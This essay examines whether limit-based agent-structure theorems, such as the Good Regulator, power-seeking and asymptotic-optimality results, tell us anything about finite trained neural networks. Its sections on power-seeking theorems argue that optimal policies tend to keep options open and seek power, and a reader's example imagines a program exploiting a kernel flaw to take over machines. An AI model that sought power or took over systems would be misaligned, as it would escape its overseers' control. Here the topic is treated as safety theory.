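# The gap between asymptotic agent-structure theorems and finite trained neural networks

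## What agent-structure theorems claim, and the objection that they hold only in a limit

An agent-structure theorem is a mathematical result showing that any system that achieves goals well enough must have a particular internal structure, or at least contain particular information. Usually this is a world model, meaning information sufficient to predict how the environment responds to actions. More ambitious versions add a planning or search process and a representation of goals. Researchers also call these results selection theorems, because any process that selects systems for good behaviour, such as neural network training, would then select for the structure too. The work belongs mostly to agent foundations, a branch of AI safety research that studies what an agent is in general before studying how any particular AI system works.

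These theorems are attractive because a network's performance is much easier to measure than its internals are to read. In *Agent structure problem*, the research group Dovetail hopes that external behaviour alone would give a bound on how agentic a system is. Developers already train systems until they reach a certain loss, and the group suggests that one could translate this loss into the premise of a theorem. It would also be useful to learn that behaviour does not imply agent structure, because systems could then perform reliably across many environments without being agents inside, and Dovetail considers such systems less dangerous. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) gives a related motive. If performance revealed how accurate a system's world model is, it might help people judge when to trust the system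 in conditions unlike its training.

Many of the theorems, however, hold only in a limit: for perfect performance, for an ever broader range of tasks, or for the shortest possible program. A trained network is imperfect, has often learned from a narrow range of tasks, and need not be a short program. Researchers disagree about how much a limit theorem implies about such a network.

### Behaviour, structure and the basic terms

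Two programs can behave identically but differ in structure. Bubblesort goes through a list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. Quicksort picks one element, splits the rest into smaller and larger elements, and sorts each part the same way. Given the same list, both return the same sorted list, so an observer who sees only inputs and outputs cannot tell them apart. *Behavior versus structure*, a companion page to *Agent structure problem*, uses this example and adds the general fact that infinitely many algorithms implement any given computable function.

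If every behaviour has endlessly many implementations, good behaviour alone cannot show which one a system uses, so a theorem about structure needs a further premise or a weaker conclusion. Structure still matters because it determines what a system will do on inputs nobody has tried. Agent-like behaviour, meaning reliably steering the environment toward particular outcomes across varied situations, may not continue outside the situations that someone tested. It should extend further if the system also has agent-like structure, meaning internal parts that function as a world model, a planning process and a representation of goals.

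To prove anything, one needs sharper terms, and Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, supply a set that much of the later work shares. Their environment is a controlled Markov process: a finite set of states, a set of at least two actions, and for each state $s$ and action $a$ a probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ of landing in state $s'$ next. These probabilities never change, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. A policy is the rule that turns what the system has observed, together with the goal it has received, into an action. In their setting the policy sees the full state and never randomises. A world model is any estimate $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$ of the transition probabilities whose error stays below some bound ε. (Other researchers use "world model" for a representation of the current state alone, which is a weaker thing, since it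 need not predict anything.)

Goals in this framework are built from simple sub-goals, such as reaching a given state at the next step or eventually. Sub-goals can be combined in a sequence, and the number that the agent must achieve in order is the goal depth $n$. A goal can also offer alternatives. Richens and colleagues imagine a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine, by carrying out $N$ actions in order and getting the right result each time, or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The repair has depth $N$ and the alarm has depth 1, so the combined goal has the larger depth, $N$.

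The failure rate δ measures how far an agent falls short of the best achievable. An agent has failure rate at most δ on a goal if

$$P(\text{success} \mid \pi) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'} P(\text{success} \mid \pi').$$

If the best possible robot would succeed 80% of the time, a robot with a failure rate of δ = 0.25 is guaranteed to succeed at least 60% of the time. Because δ is measured relative to the optimal agent, an agent with δ = 0 can still fail, and on a nearly hopeless task it nearly always will. In the definition that Richens and colleagues use, the guarantee must cover every goal up to depth $n$, which is a lot to require of one system.

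### From a loose question to a limit statement

The question is older than these definitions. Dovetail credits Scott Garrabrant with a short 2019 post asking whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. Garrabrant did not think the question was well specified. On this account, the task was to find definitions that would make the claim true, useful and faithful to the original idea, and Garrabrant mostly expected that none would.

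The obvious counterexample is a giant look-up table that lists an action for every possible history of observations. It could behave like an agent while containing no planning. Garrabrant did not accept it as a direct refutation, because filling in such a table might require an agent. This led to a longer version of the conjecture, that wherever a program behaves like an agent, there is agent-like architecture in the program, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to someone's attention. The longer version allows for cases like the Sphex wasp, which repeats a fixed routine whenever it meets a particular stimulus. Any search that went into the routine happened in evolution, not in the wasp. But this version is too weak for anyone worried about a neural network. Every trained network has an optimisation process in its history, so the conjecture could be true of the network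 and its training together while leaving the network itself unexplained.

The version that drew wider attention concerns the system's internal structure. Thomas Kwa wrote it down in 2022 as the goal of John Wentworth's research on the foundations of agency, and offered $5,000 for a precise statement with a proof, or for a disproof accompanied by a proof of some well-motivated weaker claim. It says that if a system steers far-away parts of the world into a relatively small part of the range of states they could be in, then it very likely has an internal world model and a search process, with "probability approaching 1 with increasing model size / optimization power / whatever". The claim therefore involved a limit from the start, and was somewhat vague about which quantity goes to infinity.

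*Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (Wentworth, 2022) specifies what a solution would have to show. A search process is a subsystem that takes in a goal from a fairly broad range, returns a plan, and interacts with the rest of the system only through that input and output. Enumerating actions one by one is the crudest form of search. The world model is also a separable part; it takes in observations and answers queries from the search. Two theorems with the same behavioural premise can therefore establish very different things, and Wentworth gives no credit to results that show only behavioural equivalence. Wentworth expected the limit "mainly to allow compression arguments".

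Wentworth also added a condition missing from the premise, that the steering has to be robust. A reader's comment on the post shows why, with the example of a computer that waits 24 hours and then uses an unknown flaw in the Linux kernel to take over machines across the internet. The computer steers far-away parts of the world into a narrow set of states with no model and no planning, but only until somebody patches the flaw. Another reader replied that a system able to plan would look for another flaw.

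In 2024, Alex Altair of Dovetail stated the idea almost as a formula. In his setup, an environment emits an observation, the policy updates its memory and emits an action, and the environment changes state. This loop runs for $t$ steps.

The construction begins with a class of environments and a class of policies. The environments must be diverse, because simple tricks can succeed in a simple class. For example, if the class contained only mazes without loops, and success meant getting out eventually, the rule "keep to the left wall" would score perfectly, though nobody would call it an agent. The policies must have internal workings as well as inputs and outputs, or there would be no structure to measure. The class of policies should be wide enough to include look-up tables, ideal maximisers and real machine-learning models, whatever their structure turns out to be.

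Now run every policy in every environment for $t$ steps, score the results, and discard the policies that score badly. Altair first states this filter as a minimum score and then runs into a snag. With two possible actions per step there are only $2^t$ action sequences, so only finitely many scores are possible, and a bar that rises without end eventually removes every policy. The remedy is to measure the gap δ from ideal performance instead. (This δ is an overall shortfall across the environment class, where the δ of Richens and colleagues applies goal by goal and is relative to the optimum. In both cases 0 is ideal.)

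Look-up tables pass the performance filter, since any well-performing policy has a table that copies it. Altair therefore caps the length of the policy's program. Altair calls this length $n$, but $n$ already stands for goal depth, so we write $L$. A table needs a row for every sequence of observations, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with time, so a tight enough cap removes the table and keeps any compressed program that does the same job. The cap must still leave room for at least one genuine agent, or no well-performing policy will remain.

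The last ingredient is a score, struct(π), from 0 for a look-up table to 1 for an ideal agent. What Altair would like is a function η of the three quantities such that every surviving policy satisfies

$$\text{struct}(\pi) \;\ge\; 1-\eta(t,\delta,L), \qquad \text{with } \eta(t,\delta,L)\to 0 \text{ as } t\to\infty \text{ and } \delta\to 0.$$

Altair writes ε instead of η and sends δ to infinity. That limit is apparently left over from the raw score that δ replaced; δ is a shortfall, so it has to go to zero for the statement to make sense. By itself, the left half of the formula is a vacuous bound, a guarantee so weak that every possible system satisfies it. If η = 1 everywhere, the inequality only requires a policy's structure score to be at least 0, which is true of every policy. The formula is informative only because of how η shrinks.

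Altair says the statement is not yet a conjecture, because most of the objects in it, especially the structure score, have a type but no definition. The joint limit might not exist, in which case one could only let $t$ grow with δ fixed, or tighten performance with $t$ fixed. A family of policies might also reach perfect performance in the limit with no agent structure. Altair shares the critic's doubt that the statement covers a given finite network, and does not expect the policies that survive at arbitrary finite values of run time, performance and length to be particularly agent-structured. Structure should increase as run time and required performance go up and permitted length comes down.

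### Optimality, breadth and compression

In this literature, "in the limit" refers to at least three different idealisations, and a network can be close to one but far from the others.

In the optimality limit, the failure rate approaches zero or is assumed to be zero. Harwood and colleagues study the case where it is exactly zero. They prove that, if all environments are equally likely a priori, a deterministic policy that is optimal for a single non-constant reward function carries a fixed number of bits about its environment. That number is the number of states times the logarithm of the number of actions. In almost every environment only one policy is optimal, so the theorem doesn't apply to a policy that chooses the wrong action in even one state.

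The breadth limit widens what the system has to be good at. The class of environments may grow, the goals may get deeper, or the targets may lie further away in the world. Altair considers breadth as a second way to rule out look-up tables, because any finite table lacks rows for some larger class of environments, while a real agent might cope with them.

Compression pushes $L$ down toward the shortest program that still performs. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025) explains that a table with enough entries takes a longer program than computing the function does. Favoring short programs therefore rules out such tables, but it does not show that the remaining short program plans. The left-wall rule, for example, is very short and does no planning.

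A network that plays one board game may come close to optimal play, but only in that one environment. A general-purpose language model covers many environments but makes many errors. Compression is harder to interpret because Kwa's statement involves increasing model size, while Altair's filter favors shorter descriptions. The two are compatible only if larger networks tend to learn programs that are short relative to their capacity. That may be true, but it would be a fact about how training works, which no theorem about agents will establish.

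### The objection, and the reply to it

A limit statement guarantees that the missing structure eventually becomes negligible, but not how soon. Suppose performance were already ideal. If η shrank like $1/\sqrt{t}$, the missing structure would fall to a tenth after a hundred steps. If η shrank like $1/\ln\ln t$, that would take about $10^{9566}$ steps. Both functions go to zero, so both satisfy the limit statement. Theorems that assume exact optimality are even less informative here, because they need not imply anything at a failure rate of one in a thousand.

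Real networks also do not meet the premises. "Real agents are rarely optimal", as Richens and colleagues put it, least of all in complex environments and on tasks that string many sub-goals together over a long time. Certain learning algorithms have been proved to converge on the optimal policy, but those proofs mostly concern tabular methods, which store a separate value for every state and are unusable on large problems. There are few such proofs for neural networks. There is also doubt about whether networks are approaching the ideal at all, since an optimal policy for anything like the real world would be extremely complicated and would need unlimited computation. In a tiny game, a complete list of correct moves is hard to tell apart from a skilled player, but in a large game the list could not exist, and facts about it may not help us understand the player.

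Narrow training is a further problem, because the theorems' premises range over a broad class of environments or goals, whereas a training loss is an average over whatever data the developers used. A network that has learned only a left-wall rule for a narrow distribution can still have a low loss on that distribution. This is a direct objection to Dovetail's suggestion that loss might translate into the premise of a theorem, and it does not depend on the complaint about rates. Even if someone found η explicitly, with excellent constants, the result would still not apply to a network that nobody had tested broadly enough to satisfy the premise.

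Critics have publicly raised parts of this objection, though usually against agent foundations as a whole rather than Altair's limit statement. The clearest exchange is in the comments on *Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025), an essay on why the field is neither quite mathematics nor quite science. Nate Showell compared the field to string theory, saying that both choose a subject matter that shields them from experiment, and argued that the persistent lack of a bridge from idealised models to real systems made the models' relevance doubtful. An anonymous commenter offered an analogy that fits the missing rate, that a proof that an algorithm runs in polynomial time is of little practical use if the constants are enormous. Altair replied that most work in the field does not proceed by reasoning about idealised superintelligences, and that the aim is a theory with testable predictions about current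 and near-future systems. Altair also said that no such theory was ready to be tested and that a few more years of work would be no surprise, so the bridge Showell asked for is still missing.

The better defence is that it makes sense to start with the optimal case, because it is usually easier to analyse than the nearly optimal one and solving it shows which quantities matter. One can then ask which differences between the simplified system and the real one would break the result. Work on the power-seeking theorems followed this order. These theorems are closely related to selection theorems, although *Some existing selection theorems* does not count them as such. The early versions showed only that, for most reward functions, optimal policies tend to keep their options open. Later versions replaced optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability, which means roughly that changing the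 goal given to a decision procedure readily changes the outcomes it steers toward. This condition also covers some policies produced by reinforcement learning and procedures that settle for a good-enough outcome.

Altair's formula was meant to become quantitative, so that someone could enter a model's parameter count, running time and performance and get back the minimum amount of agent structure it must have. An explicit η would do that at finite values, and the limit is only a minimum condition on η's shape. Still, this defence depends on future results, which may be impossible to obtain, because there is no rate to find if policies with no agent structure can come arbitrarily close to ideal performance.

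The bet has partly succeeded for world models. Richens and colleagues define an optimal agent, relax the definition to allow a failure rate δ on goals up to depth $n$, and prove a numerical bound on the error of the world model that can be recovered from such an agent's policy. Their conclusion covers transition probabilities but not the planning process or the representation of goals, which are the other two parts of what Altair means by an agent.

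## Theorems that hold only at the limit

Richens and colleagues proved a bound that covers imperfect agents. Most earlier results apply only to an agent whose shortfall is exactly zero or shrinks toward zero. To see how much this restriction can matter, suppose that η in Altair's formula, the share of the agent-like structure that a policy might lack, depends only on the failure rate δ. Nobody knows the form of this function, but here are three possibilities.

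| Failure rate δ | η = δ | η = 1/ln(1/δ) | η = 1 for every δ above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.43 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 1 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.07 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A perfect agent has the full structure in every column. An agent with a failure rate of 1% must have 99% of it if η = δ, and 78% if η is logarithmic. If η is a cliff, as in the last column, the agent may have none of it.

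The cliff would violate Altair's limit statement, because the cliff's limit as δ goes to zero is 1. But it is consistent with any theorem about optimal agents, since such a theorem fixes only the bottom row of the table. So people use "asymptotic" for two claims of different strength, one about agents as they approach optimality and one about agents that are exactly optimal.

For programs of bounded length, a theorem about optimal agents implies a limit theorem. There are fewer than $2^{L+1}$ programs of at most $L$ bits. If each runs for a fixed number of steps in a fixed class of environments, their scores form a finite list, so there is a smallest nonzero gap from the ideal score, δ_min. Any program in this set with a smaller gap is exactly optimal, so the theorem applies to every program whose gap is below δ_min. This doesn't help much, because the argument allows δ_min to be as small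 as 10⁻⁵⁰.

### What philosophers of science say about limits

Physicists often rely on limits, for example when they treat a gas as having infinitely many molecules, and philosophers have asked what justifies this. Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, distinguishes two things that people tend to confuse. An approximation is an inexact description of the system being studied. An idealisation is a second system, real or fictitious, some of whose properties inexactly describe the first. Taking a limit may produce one without the other. In Norton's example, a sphere of radius 1 is stretched in one direction into an ever longer ellipsoid. The ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 3π/4, about 2.36, but its shape approaches an infinite cylinder, whose ratio is 2. The cylinder therefore gives the wrong ratio for long ellipsoids, however long they are.

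An optimal agent is an idealisation, so proving that it has a property does not prove that nearly optimal networks have it too.

Butterfield (2011), in *Less is Different*, explains why whether a limit is a good guide to finite cases can depend on the property in question. For example, a function might equal −1 to the left of −1/N and +1 to the right of 1/N, with a straight ramp in between. As N grows, the ramp gets steeper, and in the limit it becomes a jump. The function is continuous for every finite N but not in the limit, so the limit is a bad guide to whether it is continuous. The limit is a good guide to the function's height at any given point, because that height converges to its limiting value. Butterfield argues that in examples like this a weaker version of the limiting behaviour already appears at finite N, and that only the weaker version is physically real. However, *Spontaneous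 Symmetry Breaking in Quantum Systems* (2013) discusses models of solids in which this principle apparently fails by a wide margin.

A roulette wheel shows what a limit theorem needs before anyone can use it. Suppose the wheel has N equal arcs, alternately red and black, and some unknown bias in where it stops. Poincaré proved that if the probability density of the stopping point has a slope of at most M, the chance of red goes to one half as N grows. No casino owns a wheel with infinitely many arcs. But the argument also yields a rate. Matching points on neighbouring arcs are 2π/N apart, so the density differs between them by at most 2πM/N, and the two arcs' probabilities differ by at most M(2π/N)². Adding up the N/2 pairs gives

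$$\left|P(\text{red}) - \tfrac12\right| \;\le\; \frac{\pi^2 M}{N}.$$

With 50 arcs and M = 0.1, which allows a bias that makes one side of the wheel almost three times as likely as the other, red comes up between 48% and 52% of the time. This bound holds for a finite number of arcs, and it shows that the order of the assumptions matters, as Butterfield stresses. A fine enough wheel brings red close to 50% for any given bias, but once the wheel is fixed, a bias with a large enough M can make red nearly certain. Similarly, a theorem that guarantees good behaviour "eventually" can allow bad behaviour to last longer than anyone will live.

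### The Good Regulator theorem

The oldest well-known theorem in this area comes from cybernetics, the mid-century study of control in animals and machines. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) wanted to show that anything that controls its surroundings must build a model of them, and they thought the result would found a "theoretical neurology".

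Their setting has three variables. The system takes a random state S, the regulator responds with R, and the two together determine an outcome Z = ψ(R, S). In the proof, the regulator sees S perfectly. Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when the outcome has the lowest possible entropy,

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log p(z),$$

which measures how spread out the outcomes are and is zero if the outcome never varies. This is an odd standard of success. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* repeats an example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F, which scores very well.

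The proof first shows that an optimal regulator produces exactly one outcome in each state. Suppose that in some state s the regulator sometimes picks an action leading to outcome z₁ and sometimes one leading to z₂. Shifting probability toward whichever outcome is more common overall makes the distribution more lopsided, which lowers the entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. For example, suppose there are three equally likely states, and the regulator gets z₁ in two of them but tosses a coin between z₁ and z₃ in the other. Then z₁ occurs 5/6 of the time and the entropy is 0.65 bits. If the regulator always chooses z₁ instead, the entropy falls to zero. An optimal regulator may still choose randomly among actions that all lead to the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby call this randomness unnecessary complexity. The simplest optimal regulator has none, so its action is a function of the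 state, R = h(S). They call such a regulator a model of the system, and they concede that other optimal regulators need not be models.

A constant policy can count as a model under the Good Regulator Theorem, because a constant is also a function. Suppose a water tank has a lid, S is the rainfall, and Z is the water level. Leaving the lid shut keeps the level the same whatever the weather. The outcome has zero entropy and the policy has no randomness, so the shut lid counts as a model of the rain under the theorem. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* makes the same point about constant regulators and concludes that the result is a neat theorem about random variables that doesn't tell us much about models.

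The theorem assumes optimal regulation, but its main lemma still holds approximately when regulation is imperfect. Suppose perfect regulation is possible, so that the lowest achievable entropy of the outcome Z is zero. Learning the state S cannot raise the uncertainty about Z on average, so H(Z|S) ≤ H(Z). A regulator within 0.01 bits of the ideal therefore leaves at most 0.01 bits of randomness in the outcome once the state is known. Because this bound shrinks in direct proportion to the regulator's error, the usual objection to limit theorems has little force here. The theorem's problem is that its conclusion is too weak, which a better rate would not fix.

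John Wentworth's repair, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, strengthens the conclusion. The regulator receives information in two stages and must choose what to remember from the first before it sees the second, which determines which of many "games" it has to play. Suppose it plays every game optimally while storing as little as possible, and the games are varied enough that any two different beliefs about the system require different play in at least one of them. Then its memory must hold exactly the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to the system's states after the first stage. A constant policy cannot meet these conditions because it would fail in some of the games.

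The stronger conclusion depends more heavily on the regulator being perfect. Suppose one observation makes the probability of rain 0.500 and another makes it 0.501. A bet that costs 0.5005 and pays 1 if it rains is worth taking only in the second case, so an optimal regulator has to remember which observation it saw. A regulator that lumps the two together loses at most 0.0005 in expectation. This suggests that a slightly imperfect regulator can have a slightly coarser memory, but Wentworth's proof gives no general rate relating the two. The theorem also assumes that the regulator stores as little information as possible, which a trained network has no obvious reason to do.

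In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) drop the assumptions of minimal entropy and simplicity. They require only that the regulator keep the combined state of itself and its environment inside some "good" set forever, provided that state starts in the right place. They prove that an observer can then always interpret the regulator as having beliefs about its environment, which it updates consistently as sensor readings arrive. To construct these beliefs, let R now be a set of joint states that lies inside the good set and that the system never leaves once it is there. When the regulator is in internal state x, the observer credits it with the belief that the environment is in one of the states y for which (x, y) belongs to R.

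Even a doorstop satisfies this theorem, because its one internal state counts as a fixed belief that the environment is somewhere in the acceptable region. Virgo and colleagues use this example to explain why their theorem is compatible with the many robots and simulated creatures that do their tasks with no apparent model. They also stress that the beliefs belong to the observer's interpretation as much as to the machine. The theorem therefore gives almost no basis for inferring what is inside a network from how well it performs. Its premise still contains a limit, because the regulator must succeed forever, which excludes even a thermostat that is certain to fail once in a century.

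### Why optimal policies keep their options open

The power-seeking theorems have a similar premise, but their conclusions are about behaviour instead of internal structure. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) proves the version for optimal policies. It shows that in environments with certain symmetries, "most" reward functions favour keeping options open. Here "most" means that if you shuffle any reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way, at least half of the resulting reward functions make it optimal to go where there are more options.

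In a simple example of the mechanism, a boat drifts toward a fork in a river and cannot turn back. The left branch leads to one harbour, and the right branch leads to a lake with three. The boat's reward depends only on where it ends up, and each harbour has a different reward. There are 24 ways to assign the four rewards to the harbours, and in 18 of them the best harbour is on the lake, so an optimal pilot steers right for three quarters of the assignments.

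Suppose the rewards are 1.000, 0.999, 0.998 and 0.997. A pilot who always steers left, whatever the assignment, never falls more than 0.3% short of the best possible reward, yet never keeps an option open. So the theorem's conclusion about optimal policies need not hold for slightly suboptimal ones, at least when the rewards are this close together.

Turner and Prasad Tadepalli removed the optimality assumption in 2022, partly because, as they noted, trained agents need not be even approximately reward-optimal. They replaced it with retargetability, which the river example illustrates. A pilot who always heads for the worst harbour turns right as often as the optimal pilot, because the worst harbour is also on the lake in 18 of the 24 assignments. The count requires only that the pilot's destination changes when someone moves the rewards, not that the pilot is good at getting reward. The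 pilot who always goes left is the exception because moving the rewards never changes that pilot's destination.

The retargetability theorem avoids the limit by replacing the premise of optimality, so nobody had to work out how fast an optimality theorem degrades. But retargetability is a property of a whole procedure that maps goals to outcomes, such as a training process run with many different reward functions, and a single finished network is only one output of that procedure. Applying the theorem to trained systems therefore requires knowing how the results of training would have changed under other rewards. Developers could test this on a small scale, but the theorem doesn't supply the answer.

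Turner later became more doubtful about drawing any conclusions about trained systems from reward functions. *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that reward in reinforcement learning strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that there is no general reason to expect the resulting agent to pursue reward. If that is right, a theorem about policies that maximise a reward function may not describe what training produces, even approximately, and δ → 0 would be the wrong limit to take.

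### Optimal eventually

Reinforcement-learning theory also has a limit in time. A learner that starts out ignorant of its environment cannot act optimally from the first step, so theorists ask whether it gets there eventually. A policy π is asymptotically optimal for a class of environments if, in every environment μ of the class,

$$V^{*}_{\mu}(h_t) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_t) \;\to\; 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty.$$

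Here $h_t$ is everything that has happened up to time $t$, $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the learner's expected reward from that point on, and $V^{*}_{\mu}$ is the expected reward of the best possible policy from the same point.

The definition compares the best policy's reward with the learner's, both starting from the learner's current situation. Suppose a robot learner drives off a cliff on day three, and every action after that earns zero reward. The best policy for the wrecked robot then also earns zero, so the difference remains zero and the learner meets the definition despite having destroyed itself.

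In their paper on curiosity and the asymptotically optimal agent, Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter prove that an agent guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment will, given an assumption about the true environment, be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. However long the agent has been running, some untried sequence of actions might turn out to be the best one, so it can never stop exploring, and in a dangerous world one of its experiments is eventually fatal.

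That theorem is also a limit statement and deserves the same suspicion. Suppose an agent explores at step t with probability 1/t, and one exploration in a hundred is fatal. The agent never stops exploring, so it eventually dies with probability 1. But its chance of surviving T steps is roughly $T^{-0.01}$, which is about 87% after a million steps and still about half after 10³⁰. With a different exploration schedule, the agent could die within an hour, and it would still be true that it dies with probability 1.

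Other notions of optimality for general learners are less informative. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Pareto optimality in this class therefore cannot distinguish good policies from bad ones.

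Sometimes the proof of an eventual guarantee contains a number after all, and then one can check whether the number is any use. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, design a learner that hands control to a human mentor whenever it expects to learn a lot by exploring. They prove that it eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor does. Under a further assumption, its world model eventually includes the fact that meddling with the outside world will not raise its reward, which removes an incentive to seek power. Along the way they bound how much it explores. Writing $p_i$ for the probability of exploring in episode $i$, their argument gives

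$$\mathbb{E}\sum_i p_i^2 \;\le\; \frac{\eta_{\text{exp}}\,\text{Ent}(w)}{w(\pi^h)\,w(\mu)},$$

where $\eta_{\text{exp}}$ is a constant that sets how eager the learner is to explore, Ent(w) is the entropy of its initial beliefs, and the denominator multiplies the initial probabilities it gave to the true mentor and the true environment. Those probabilities are the trouble. A learner that considers all computable hypotheses typically gives one that takes k bits to write down a probability of about $2^{-k}$. If the mentor and the environment took only 100 bits each, which is absurdly little for a person and a world, the denominator would be $2^{-200}$, and the bound would allow something like 10⁶⁰ episodes of heavy exploration. Cohen and colleagues do not pretend otherwise about practicality. They call the learner "not remotely tractable" and hope that its design features will carry over to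 systems people can build.

### Counting the rows of a look-up table

The argument from compression has an initial advantage because its central calculation needs no limit. Philosophers have discussed look-up tables since Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which describes a machine that stores a list of every sensible conversation of a certain length. The machine converses by finding the exchange so far in the list and reading off the next line. Block argued that it would be no more intelligent than a toaster, however well it talked. He wanted to show that behaviour does not settle whether a system is intelligent, so the machine only had to be logically possible. Scott Aaronson replied in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that the table's size is what matters. The table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, so an argument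 about machines that could exist has to count resources.

Suppose a system receives one binary observation per step. By step t it could have seen any of $2^t$ histories, and a complete table needs a row for each. That is about 10¹² rows at step 40 and about 10³⁰ at step 100. With one bit per row for a yes-or-no action, the table for step 40 takes about 140 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. The table for step 100 would not fit in all the storage on Earth. A network with a trillion 16-bit parameters has room for the complete tables for all steps up to 42, and doubling its size adds room for one more step. The table grows faster when observations are richer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a table of what to say after every three-word sequence needs more than 10¹⁴ rows.

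So we don't need to take a limit to conclude that a large language model is not a complete look-up table. Of the arguments considered here, this one applies most directly to real networks, because the rate is known and exponential.

However, the calculation rules out only the complete table, and a system doesn't need rows for histories it will never meet. If 90 of the 100 observations are predictable and the other 10 are coin flips, only 1,024 full histories can occur. A table covering every step of those histories has at most 102,400 rows, and even if each row stores its whole history, the table takes up little more than a megabyte. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of unpredictable observations, and a narrow environment may have few of these.

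Allowing a small failure rate shrinks the table even when every history is possible. Suppose each of the 100 observations comes out the usual way 99% of the time, independently of the others and of anything the system does. All 10³⁰ histories are then possible, but the roughly 4.1 million with at most four unusual observations make up 99.7% of the probability. A system can use a table to copy an ideal agent's actions in those histories and act arbitrarily in the rest. If scores run from 0 to 1, its average score is at most 0.0034 below the ideal agent's. The table takes up roughly 5 gigabytes, and using it requires no planning.

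The cliff described at the start of this section appears in this example once the policy's length is capped at 10 gigabytes. If choosing the right action matters in every history, the table cannot perform perfectly under the cap, because it would need all 10³⁰ rows. A table can fit under the cap if an average shortfall of a third of a percent is allowed. A theorem that assumed exact optimality and a length cap could therefore be correct about this environment, while its conclusion was false of a policy that almost any benchmark would score as perfect. The example depends on averaging, because the table does terribly in the rare histories it leaves out. A guarantee that had to hold in each of those histories separately would exclude the table again.

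Bundles of heuristics are harder to rule out than tables. A heuristic such as "keep to the left wall" covers a huge number of histories with one short rule, so the exponential growth in histories does not exclude it. Whether a bundle is longer than a planner depends on how many different rules the environment requires. If a world model and a planning process together took 100 million bits and each rule took 1,000, the planner would be the shorter program only if the environment required more than 100,000 rules. With fewer rules, a preference for short programs favours the bundle.

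Even past that point, the preference for short programs has to be strong to make a difference. A length cap rules out the bundle of heuristics only if the cap is close to the planner's length, and the trillion-parameter network has room for 16 billion rules of that size. Training may push networks toward programs much shorter than their parameters could hold. If it doesn't, a cap set by the network's size would rule out almost no bundles of heuristics.

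## Error bounds for agents with a guaranteed level of competence

Two theorems show that a slightly imperfect agent must still have some of the world-model structure of a perfect one. One concerns agents that cope with changes to their environment, and the other concerns agents that pursue many different goals in an environment with fixed rules. Both assume guaranteed competence, meaning that the agent falls short of the best achievable performance by at most a stated amount in every situation the theorem covers.

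### Agents that adapt to a changed environment

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) describes the environment as a causal Bayesian network, which consists of a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and the probability of each variable's values given the values of its direct causes. The agent makes one decision, and its utility (a number measuring how good the outcome is) depends on that decision and on some of the variables.

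The environment can then shift. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that does not depend on any other variable, for example by fixing its value or by swapping yes and no. A mixture applies one intervention with some probability and another otherwise. The agent knows which shift has occurred and must decide without retraining.

Their first theorem assumes that the agent decides optimally under every mixture of local interventions. It also assumes that the best decision depends on how the variables are distributed, and that the decision does not affect the variables that matter for the utility, which excludes most control tasks. In almost every decision problem that meets these conditions, the agent's decisions determine the causal network for all the variables that influence the utility, including the arrows and the probabilities. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as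 one where a variable affects how much the utility fluctuates but not its average.

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent switches from one choice to another. Suppose a farmer must decide whether to cover a crop for the night. A covered crop is worth 0.6 in any weather, while an uncovered one is worth 1 without frost and 0 with frost, so covering is better when the chance of frost is above 0.4. On clear nights the chance of frost is 0.8, but an observer doesn't know this.

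The observer tells the farmer that the night will be an ordinary clear one with probability q, and that otherwise heaters will prevent frost. The chance of frost on an ordinary clear night is 0.8, which the observer doesn't know, so the overall chance is 0.8q. As q rises from zero, an optimal farmer starts covering the crop at q = 0.5, where the overall chance of frost reaches 0.4. The observer knows what the crop is worth in each case, and can therefore calculate that covering it becomes worthwhile at a 0.4 chance of frost. Dividing 0.4 by 0.5 gives the unknown probability, 0.8. If the same procedure gives a different answer for cloudy nights, the sky must influence the frost.

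Suppose the farmer is imperfect and may lose up to r in expected utility. (Richens and Everitt call this loss δ, but it is an absolute amount, whereas the failure rate δ is a share of the best achievable performance.) With r = 0.02, the farmer can switch anywhere between q = 0.475 and q = 0.525, so the observer's estimate is between 0.76 and 0.84. Doubling r roughly doubles the error.

The second theorem of Richens and Everitt generalises this. When r is small, the error in every recovered probability grows linearly with r. They also prove a converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find decisions whose loss grows linearly with the model's error.

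### What counts as a small loss

In their Appendix D, Richens and Everitt define a small loss as one much smaller than the best achievable expected utility. They rescale utility to run from 0 to 1, so in practice they require r to be much less than 1. But the error formulas in the same appendix depend on a different ratio,

$$\xi = \frac{r}{\Delta_0},$$

where Δ₀ is the amount at stake in the reference situation. For the farmer, this is the night with heaters, when leaving the crop uncovered is better by 0.4. If an optimal agent would switch at q, an imperfect one can switch anywhere between q(1−ξ) and q(1+ξ).

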